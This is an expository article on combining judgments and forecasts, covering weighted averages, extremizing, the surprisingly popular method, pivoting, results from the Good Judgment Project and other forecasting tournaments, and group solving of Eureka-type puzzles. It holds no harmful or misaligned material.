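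One compromise is to move the estimated weights part of the way towards equality. When estimated and equal weights add the same extra error, as they nearly do after 32 results in the example, weights halfway between them add only half as much. The best fraction to move has the same form as the fraction for past winners, because both depend on how real differences compare with luck. A select crowd is a rougher compromise that uses the track record only to choose its members, so it needs less data than a full set of weights.

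Researchers are still looking for better ways to set the weights. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) uses current forecasts as well as past ones. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate weights from a single series, using artificial data for which the right weights are known. The supply of artificial data is unlimited, but the method works only as well as those data resemble the real series.

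### When to follow one expert

Suppose an expert and another judge are both unbiased, their errors have correlation r, and the other judge's errors have k times the standard deviation of the expert's. Giving the other judge a small share of the weight reduces expected squared error if rk is below 1. If negative weights are not allowed, the expert should therefore get all the weight only if rk is at least 1 for every other judge. For that to hold at a correlation of 0.5, the others must be at least twice as noisy as the expert, and at 0.8, at least 1.25 times as noisy. If the others' errors are independent of the expert's, giving them some weight always helps, however inaccurate they are, although the right weight may be tiny.

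An expert can beat a plain average, but that only helps people who know who the expert is. Mannes and colleagues give the example of a diner who has a cardiac arrest. The other diners should ask for a doctor rather than take a vote, because doctors are much more skilled than the others at treating it and their training is easy to check.

Credentials are often much less informative. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 ways of motivating people to work harder at a task. Experts with more citations, higher academic rank or more relevant experience were no more accurate, and the average forecast beat 96% of the individual forecasts. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of forecasts about natural resources, also found that no measure of expertise clearly identified the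 better judges in advance. Confidence and talkativeness can also mislead people. Mannes and colleagues conclude that groups can usually identify their better members but not their best one.

When there are no known answers to test people on, a computer can estimate their ability from how often they agree with the majority. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* describes an experiment that pooled people's answers to an IQ test. A majority vote of 15 people scored about 115, and weighting people by these estimates added two or three points. This weighting works only where the majority is usually right, and it lowers the weight of an expert who alone is right.

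Even a crowd of 100 scored only 120, although a group that size probably includes someone who would score above 135. The organiser would have a good chance of finding that person by marking a sample of the answers.

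## Private information and averaged probabilities

Suppose five analysts each say a company has a 70% chance of missing its next debt payment, and all five would have said 50% before looking into it. Any weighted average of their forecasts is 70%, whatever their track records. Whether 70% is the right pooled answer depends on where their evidence came from.

If five analysts start at even odds and each arrives at 70% after reading the same report, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the right pooled probability is 70%. If each has separate, independent evidence, the right probability is much higher. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so each analyst's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Five independent pieces of evidence multiply the even starting odds by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, which gives a probability of 98.6%.

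Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Let L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of a probability p, and let p₀ be the probability that the shared evidence supports on its own. If the private evidence is independent, the right pooled probability P satisfies

L(P) = L(p₀) + Σ [L(pᵢ) − L(p₀)],

where pᵢ is the forecast of analyst i. The formula counts the shared evidence once and adds what each analyst contributes.

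| What the shared evidence supports | Each analyst says | Right pooled answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (all evidence is private) | 70% | 98.6% |
| 60% | 70% | 93% |
| 70% (all evidence is shared) | 70% | 70% |

Because the forecasts are the same in every row, someone pooling them can't tell which row applies without estimating the overlap from past questions or asking the analysts for more information.

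### Why averages are underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that averaging has this problem even when every forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If calibrated forecasts differ, any weighted average that uses more than one of them is uncalibrated, with probabilities too close to the middle.

Take two forecasters with independent evidence, each of whom says 70% half the time and 30% the other half.

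| Forecasts | Share of questions | Average forecast | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 70% | 29% | 70% | 84% |
| One says 70%, the other 30% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Both say 30% | 29% | 30% | 16% |

Both forecasters are calibrated, but events happen 84% of the time when their average is 70%. In the long run, each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.210 and their average has 0.193, so the average beats both. Replacing the average with the frequencies in the last column would lower the score to 0.181.

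If the average forecasts were calibrated, their Brier score would be 0.227 instead of 0.193. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that, for calibrated forecasters, this gap is twice the forecasters' average disagreement. With Brier scores, disagreement is the variance of the forecasts, which also appears in the squared-error identity. Calibrated forecasters who often disagree must therefore have different information, and their average needs a larger correction.

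Real forecasters also disagree because they make mistakes. *Forecast combinations* describes work by Hora (2004) showing that an average can be better calibrated than the individual forecasts if the forecasters are overconfident. Averaging pulls the probabilities towards the middle, which offsets the forecasters' tendency to make them too extreme.

### Extremizing

Extremizing corrects an underconfident average by moving it away from 50%. The usual formula multiplies its log-odds by a constant a:

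L(new probability) = a × L(average probability).

If a is 2.5 and the average is 70%, the odds rise from 2.33 to 2.33²·⁵, or about 8.3, which is a probability of 89%. For the five analysts, the right value of a is 5 if all their evidence is private, about 3.1 for the case in the middle row of the table, and 1 if all of it is shared.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations for why the correction helps. First, errors have less room on one side near the ends of the scale. If the best possible forecast is 90%, someone can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. They don't pull the median this way if high and low errors are equally common. Second, forecasters sensibly hold back because they know they are missing information. Someone with strong evidence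 may say only 70% because there may be contrary evidence they haven't seen. The group as a whole has more evidence than its typical member, so it can justify more confidence. This caution moves both the mean and the median towards 50%.

Baron and colleagues tested the formula on nearly 2,000 people's forecasts of international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, they split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise. They found the value of *a* that gave the lowest average Brier score on two-option questions.

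| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The median needed less correction than the mean, and the experts, who presumably felt they were missing less information, needed less than the others. The reported improvements are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the value of a using the same questions on which they measured the gain. They also left out one question they considered misleading, on which the mean was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing hurts accuracy most on such questions.

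Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a one-parameter formula on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. The formula averages the log-odds before extremizing, which gives more weight to confident forecasts. For example, the average of 50% and 99% is 74.5% on the probability scale but 91% on the log-odds scale. Baron and colleagues found that this method did slightly better than averaging the probabilities first. However, forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% need special treatment because their log-odds are infinite.

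### When extremizing backfires

Moving a forecast from 70% to 89% improves its expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 80% of the time, the midpoint between the two. If the analysts all read the same report and 70% is right, extremizing worsens the expected score from 0.210 to 0.247.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, found a much smaller gain from extremizing than Baron and colleagues had. They asked 459 people to judge school science statements, 500 in all, as true or false and give probabilities. They set the extremizing parameter *a* at 2.5 in advance, based on the earlier results. Extremizing improved the simple average by only about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, equivalent to a fall of 0.004 in the Brier score. It made individual forecasts about 4 points worse on average, since one person's forecast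 has no pooled evidence to justify the extra confidence. It also made forecasts from a method that already corrected for overlapping information about 2 points worse.

Overconfident forecasts can need the opposite correction. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best value of a was below 1, which moves the average towards 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls this anti-extremizing and examines when to use it.

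The formula can also move a forecast in the wrong direction, because it moves averages away from 50% even when that is the wrong starting point. Suppose 5% of a bank's borrowers default, and two loan officers with independent evidence each give one borrower a 20% chance of defaulting. Each officer's evidence raises the estimated risk above 5%, and together the evidence supports a probability of 54%. Extremizing their average with a = 2.5 instead lowers the forecast from 20% to 3%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) therefore recommend moving the average away from the marginal mean, which here is the 5% default rate.

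Organisers of forecasting tournaments can fit the parameter *a* to hundreds of past questions. With few past results, choosing *a* is largely guesswork, and the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives this extra freedom as a reason for scepticism. For a single question with no history, it may be better to ask the crowd for more information.

### The surprisingly popular answer

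Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method that needs only one extra question. Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. The method works as follows:

1. Each person answers yes or no.
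2. Each person predicts what percentage of the others will say yes.
3. The organiser averages these predictions and compares them with the actual vote.
4. The answer that got more votes than people predicted wins, even if it came second.

People who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, so they too expect a large yes vote. The actual yes vote is lower than the average prediction, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

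Weighting votes by confidence did not correct the majority, because both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence alone cannot, in general, identify the correct answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Like the example of the five analysts, their proof uses two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers. The second question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The figures come from their idealised model, not from a survey.

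| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The method works in this model because an answer gets more votes if it is true than if it is false. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People who know these two figures but are unsure which applies will predict a yes vote between them. The average prediction must therefore be too high if the true figure is 60%, so "no" gets more votes than predicted, and too low if it is 90%, so "yes" does. The method doesn't need anyone's track record, because the informed minority affects both the vote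 and the predictions.

The proof assumes a very large crowd whose members share the same background knowledge and know how the vote would split under each answer. Their private evidence must be independent once the truth is fixed, and they must answer honestly. The method still works if people predict only the vote they would expect if their own answer were right. If some people find the prediction too hard and say 50%, the result moves closer to an ordinary majority vote. But if the crowd's evidence as a whole is misleading, as it was for the jurors who all saw the same hair, the method will give the answer that evidence supports.

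### How well it works in practice

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions. Students evaluated statements about state capitals, 39 people recruited online answered general knowledge questions, 25 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of artworks. The method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, including 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge.

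The choice of questions favoured the method. Every statement about a capital named the state's largest city, which people tend to assume is the capital. The researchers also chose the general knowledge questions so that the majority in earlier tests was wrong on about half of them. Majorities are usually right more often, which leaves fewer errors for any other method to correct.

When an artwork was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of judging it to be worth more than $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote in effect counted this shared knowledge once for each voter. The surprisingly popular method removed this bias toward low prices by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. It was as good at telling expensive works from cheap ones as the best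 individuals in each group, whom the researchers could identify only afterwards.

Predicting future events has proved harder. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied the method to the 256 games of an American football season, using people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. After correcting a coding error, Lee and colleagues reported that the method predicted 170 games correctly, slightly fewer than a majority vote of the same people. The method beat 69 of 94 media experts, tied with six and lost to 19.

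One of those games shows how fragile the method can be. Only 22% of participants expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but on average participants guessed that 20% would expect this. The method therefore picked the Browns, and the Steelers won. A two-point difference, which could easily be an error in people's guesses about one another, outweighed a 78% majority. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom* extends the method to allow statistical inference, so an organiser can account for this kind of uncertainty.

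In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020), Rutchick, Ross and colleagues ran three more tests and registered their plans in advance. They compared the crowds with the website FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts.

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
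| Same games, best scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Same races, best scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method was slightly better than a majority vote among knowledgeable people, but the two differed by only a few events in each study. Among people who rated themselves as experts on politics, it was less accurate (71.8%) than a majority vote (77.3%). FiveThirtyEight beat both methods every time, and anyone could have chosen beforehand to follow it.

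These results make sense because the method relies on an informed minority, and there may not be one among fans predicting next Sunday's game. Some people already know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital, but the game's winner is still unknown to everyone, and most fans rely on the same public information.

### Pivoting

Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, apply a similar idea to numerical estimates. Each judge gives an estimate and also guesses the average of everyone else's estimates. The simplest version of their method, the minimal pivot, moves the mean estimate away from the mean guess by the distance between them:

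pivoted estimate = mean estimate + (mean estimate − mean guess about others).

Suppose three judges estimate the weight of a 140-pound parcel. All three have seen its 100-pound label, and each has lifted it. They trust the label and their own impression equally, so each estimate is halfway between the two. They expect the others to do the same, but they don't know what the others felt. Each judge's best guess is that the others' impressions average to that judge's own estimate, so the judge expects the others' estimates to average halfway between that figure and 100.

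| Judge | Impression from lifting | Estimate | Guess about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 110 | 105 |
| B | 140 | 120 | 110 |
| C | 160 | 130 | 115 |
| Mean | 140 | 120 | 110 |

The mean estimate of 120 pounds is 20 pounds too low because it counts the label three times, and adding more judges like these would not help. The judges' mean guess about others' estimates, 110, is even closer to the label. The 10-pound gap between the two means shows that the private evidence favors a higher weight, so the minimal pivot adds another 10 pounds to the mean estimate, bringing it to 130.

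In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) moves the mean by twice the gap, which here gives exactly 140. Rilling proves that, for a large crowd whose information follows Palley and Soll's model, this is the largest correction whose expected squared error is never higher than the mean's. The best correction depends on how many judges have private evidence and how much weight they give it, which the organiser usually doesn't know.

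This example shows how a crowd can beat all its members even when they all err in the same direction. All three estimates are too low, so no average of them with positive weights can be closer to 140 than C's estimate of 130. The minimal pivot ties with C, and the neutral pivot beats all three. Extremizing can also beat every member when the estimates are probabilities. If the five analysts' evidence is independent, 98.6% is a better forecast than any of them gave. The surprisingly popular method cannot beat every member on a single yes-or-no question, because somebody must have voted for the winning answer, but it can over a series of questions if different people are in the informed minority each time.

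Rilling compared these methods on data from 12 experiments. Both pivots had a smaller typical error than the mean in all 12, and in eight of them the neutral pivot was the most accurate of the seven methods tested. The minimal pivot reduced the error by 29% when judges estimated how often a biased coin would land heads and each had seen some flips that the others had not. It reduced the error by 7% for grocery prices, 5% for the calories in pictured meals, and less than 1% for the early games of a basketball tournament. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most with coins that landed heads about half the time and less with coins that nearly always landed the same way.

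People's guesses about others' forecasts can also help weight their own. Martinie and colleagues gave a person's probability more weight the further it was from that person's guess about the average forecast, since someone who expects everyone else to give the same answer probably has little private information. On the science statements, this method with extremizing scored 6.2 points higher than the extremized simple average and 3.4 points higher than the extremized minimal pivot. It had the best score at every level of difficulty except the easiest, where most people probably knew the answers.

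## What forecasting tournaments found

Most tests of these pooling methods used questions that already had answers, such as questions about science statements or grocery prices. In a forecasting tournament, nobody knows the answers when people make their forecasts. The organisers publish questions with exact wording and a deadline, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by 31 December 2011. Forecasters give probabilities, revise them as often as they like, and get a score once the question is settled.

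Tournaments normally use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one. Someone who thinks an event has probability p but reports q has an expected score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q equals p.

Tournament organisers can also cleanly compare a crowd with its best identifiable members by picking the top forecasters on one year's questions and testing them on the next year's.

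### The Good Judgment Project

The largest such test ran from 2011 to 2015, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based groups compete to forecast hundreds of geopolitical events. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), IARPA wanted each group to beat the combined forecast of a control group by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These margins are between two combined forecasts, so they do not show how the best individuals did.

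The project also ran experiments inside the tournament, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the first year, they randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, to discuss questions in online teams, or to trade in a prediction market. Some people in each group also took about 45 minutes of training. The more effective version of the training taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, in five separate teams and called them superforecasters.

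The table shows average individual scores in the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so the table halves their figures to put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
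| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by 8%. Compared with untrained people working alone, untrained people in teams scored 18% lower and trained teams scored 28% lower. The training effect also lasted. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across four years of tournaments.

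Superforecasters' error scores were 32% lower than those of trained teams, for several reasons. They had better track records, but they also had better teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

Skill played a part. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people's forecasts of 199 events and found consistent differences in accuracy between individuals. Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.65 between performance in one year and the next, and says about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. At that correlation, regression to the mean should have shrunk the superforecasters' lead by about a third. Yet Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic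 predictions*, reports that as a group they did not fall back in either of the first two years after selection. Working in elite teams probably improved their forecasts enough to offset the luck they lost.

The same event can still surprise many good forecasters. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, slightly worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone (lower is better).

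### Polls and markets

The project combined forecasts in two ways. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and a formula pools them. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $100, a price of $30 implies a probability of about 30%.

Many markets match buyers with sellers, which works badly when few people are trading. The alternative is an automated dealer that is always willing to trade. In the project's play-money version, the price of a "yes" contract was

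$100/(1 + e^(−(y − n)/250)),

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts traded. Buying 100 "yes" contracts in a new market raised the price from $50 to $59.87. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, report a randomised comparison of the two designs with more than 1,300 people. The automated dealer produced more accurate prices, especially on questions that attracted few traders.

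An earlier experiment, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to polls or to markets of the older kind. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, the most accurate forecasts came from team polls in which an algorithm gave more weight to people with better records. The markets fell behind mainly on questions still months from an answer.

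Market prices also leave out some of what traders know. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining market prices with people's own stated probabilities gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

### Small elite crowds and large ordinary ones

In the tournament's last season, Atanasov and colleagues compared polls and automated markets on 136 questions, using crowds of superforecasters and crowds of ordinary forecasters. The ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. These are the aggregates' scores, again on the 0-to-1 scale.

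| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.108 (404 people) | 0.087 (122 people) |
| Team poll with algorithm | 0.102 (430 people) | 0.078 (139 people) |

The superforecasters' aggregate was 20% better in the markets and 23% better in the polls. The difference between polls and markets was small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters were not randomly assigned to the two systems, but those in the markets traded alone and had nearly the same advantage, so the advantage did not depend on working in teams.

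The polling algorithm discarded old forecasts, gave the most accurate forecasters 13 to 16 times the weight of a middling one, and extremized the result. Its settings came from earlier seasons, so the last season was a fair test. The plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts had 15% less error than the full algorithm's result for the ordinary crowd. Applying the algorithm to the superforecasters' forecasts reduced the error by roughly another 10%. Selecting superforecasters therefore helped more than using the algorithm. The algorithm needed only mild extremizing, with a = 1.32 for superforecasters and 1.5 for ordinary teams, perhaps because teammates had already shared much of their information.

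A later comparison also favours superforecasters, although it comes from Good Judgment Inc, the project's commercial successor, which sells their forecasts. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared forecasts on 108 questions made on the same day by 219 superforecasters and by 14,179 users of the company's open website.

| | Average individual | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Open website | 0.130 | 0.098 |
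| Superforecasters | 0.083 | 0.073 |

The average superforecaster beat the open website's aggregate by 15%, a clear case of individuals chosen in advance outdoing an ordinary crowd. But pooling the superforecasters' forecasts did better still. The website's crowd may also have been too small to show how accurate an ordinary crowd can be, since the site had only about six new forecasts on an average matched day.

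Karvetski reports that superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that they beat a prediction market of analysts by 25 to 30%. Superforecasters beat the project's own market by about the same margin, so the result may come as much from comparing elite teams with a market as from any weakness of the analysts.

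Selecting the best forecasters has worked less well on the public forecasting website Metaculus. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, covers up to 1,033 yes-or-no questions. For each one, it pools the forecasts of the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best earlier records. These select crowds never clearly beat the whole crowd, and they did worse on average on questions with at least 100 forecasters.

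This was a harder test than the one in the tournament, because the whole crowd included the top forecasters. When they were left out of it, select crowds of 20 or more beat everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but lost on questions with more. The top Metaculus users were also volunteers who might forecast once and not return, while superforecasters updated their forecasts constantly.

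### Bias, information and noise

Satopää (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, offers a model of why some of the project's forecasters were more accurate. It treats each event as depending on a hidden quantity Z*, with the event happening if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of this quantity, Z. Three numbers describe the readings:

- bias = E[Z] − E[Z*]
- information = Cov(Z, Z*)
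- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

Bias here means consistently giving too much or too little probability to changes in the status quo. Information is the part of the readings that varies with the truth, and noise is the part that varies for other reasons. Overconfidence counts as noise, because readings that swing too widely produce probabilities too close to 0% and 100%.

The model's estimates use forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The table shows how much each change contributed, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

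| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained v. untrained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams v. trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters v. trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction made the largest contribution every time. The project had designed its training to correct biases, but nearly all the benefit came from steadier forecasts. Superforecasters had more information than others, but about half their advantage over ordinary trained teams came from less noise in their forecasts.

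This helps to explain why pooling benefits superforecasters less. Averaging also reduces noise, so pooling can give ordinary forecasters some of the noise reduction that superforecasters achieve individually. In Karvetski's data, the superforecasters' lead is 36% when individuals are compared and 25% when aggregates are compared. However, averaging cannot remove noise that forecasters share, and the noise term may also include patterns that the model does not describe.

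The model's estimates also show that the individual forecasts were weak. About 19% of the events involved a change from the status quo. Someone who knew this rate and forecast 19% every time would have scored about 0.15. In the largest comparison, untrained individuals scored 0.21, trained individuals 0.19 and trained teams 0.14. Nobody knew the exact rate beforehand, but using a rough guess of it for every forecast would have beaten the average person working alone.

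Superforecasters gave too little probability to late changes, which made their forecasts more biased than those of ordinary teams about ten days before questions closed. Satopää suspects that they were trying to finish first. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe, but taking risks can improve their chance of winning. Moving a forecast from 5% to 0.5% improves the score slightly if the event does not happen, and a forecaster who does this many times may win the contest if there are no surprises.

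### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results.

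Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If accuracy follows a bell curve, this puts the median near the 84th percentile, so about one participant in six did better. The median may have beaten a rule that predicted no change, but the evidence was weak. It did not beat a rule that extended current trends, which anyone could also have used beforehand.

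The close match between the two groups conceals some large errors, many of them shared.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI results on four benchmarks | 9.7% average probability | 24.6% average probability |
| Green hydrogen in 2024: $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured from air in 2024: 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The experts were closer on AI, and the superforecasters were closer on climate. For example, AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, so a different mix of questions could have made either group look better. AI systems now roughly match superforecasters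 at forecasting, as Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*.

### How many people beat the crowd

In the largest forecasting tournaments, almost no individual beats the pooled forecast. Kokotajlo reads a passage in Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* as saying that exactly one person, Doug Lorch, beat the Good Judgment Project's algorithm in the project's second year. By other figures in the book, Lorch beat the control group by more than 60% and the project beat it by 78%, so possibly nobody beat the algorithm. About 943 people started that year giving probabilities, so at most about one in a thousand of them outperformed it.

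Metaculus publishes a community prediction for each question, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus reports that this prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. Its average score is 14.8 points, while the average forecaster scores zero. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome probability p earns 100 × ln(p/p′) points against a rival who gave it p′, so 14.8 points corresponds to giving the outcome about 1.16 times the probability that a typical rival did.

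The community prediction does well partly because new forecasters keep updating it. Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, and an individual's forecast goes out of date unless that person revises it.

The football contest ProbabilitySports had a similar result: 6 of 2,231 players beat the crowd. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, one in six participants did. That share is much higher, but the tournament had only 38 settled questions, which leaves more room for luck, and many of its participants had already proved their skill elsewhere.

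All of these winners were identified as the best only after the results were known. Past accuracy is the best available guide to who might join them, according to *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023). But superforecasters are chosen for their past accuracy, and one picked at random from Karvetski's data would have had an expected error about 14% higher than that of the superforecasters' aggregate.

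### Questions that tournaments leave untested

A tournament question needs a definite answer by a fixed date. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that such questions do not represent the messiness of real problems. A government worried about a neighbouring country must first work out what to ask, whereas experts write the questions for tournament forecasters. Superforecasters are also a small subset of volunteers, so their results may not extend to officials who forecast as part of their jobs.

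The tournaments also provide little evidence about how well people forecast rare events. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that IARPA's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Even if they had included rarer events, the Brier score would barely have distinguished good forecasts from bad ones. If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% overstates the risk tenfold, but this worsens the expected score by only 0.00008. Detecting that difference would take an enormous number of questions.

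Most of the questions also concerned the next year or so. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they looked five years ahead. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about risks as far off as 2100, partly to find out whether people who are accurate in the short run have different views of the distant future. So far, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk are all close to zero. A good record on the first 38 questions is therefore little help in choosing between people who disagree about the risk of extinction. The next large set of answers is due in 2030.

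## Problems where the right answer must be found

The forecasters in these tournaments gave numbers, which can be nearly right. Other problems, such as finding the combination to a safe, have answers that are either right or wrong, and averaging wrong answers will not produce the right one. Somebody in the crowd has to find it, and the others have to recognise it.

### Recognising a solution

Suppose each of 11 people has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of the others. If they vote, a majority will be right only about 1% of the time, since their competence is far below one half. But if the group adopts a correct solution whenever somebody proposes one, it fails only when all 11 people fail. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, give the probability that a group of k people succeeds in this way, if each solves the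 puzzle with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| People, each with a 20% chance | Majority is right | At least one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% |
| 11 | 1% | 91% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 99% |

A plurality vote, which researchers also use to choose among many answers from one language model, falls in between. If the wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins whenever at least two of the 11 people find it, which happens 68% of the time.

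A group that always recognises a correct solution will solve any puzzle that at least one member solves, and that member can be different each time. If one of the 11 members solves half of all such puzzles and the others each solve a fifth, independently of one another, the group solves 95% of them, far more than the best member one could pick in advance.

These figures depend on a perfect check. Suppose the group accepts every right solution but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and then picks at random from those it has accepted. However many people join, its chance of being right cannot exceed

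p/(p + f(1 − p)).

If the group accepts one in ten wrong solutions, it is right at most 71% of the time, however many people it has, and 11 people already reach 70%. If it accepts every solution, it is right 20% of the time, the same as one person working alone.

Lorge and Solomon used their formula to reinterpret a 1932 experiment by the psychologist M. E. Shaw, who gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries.

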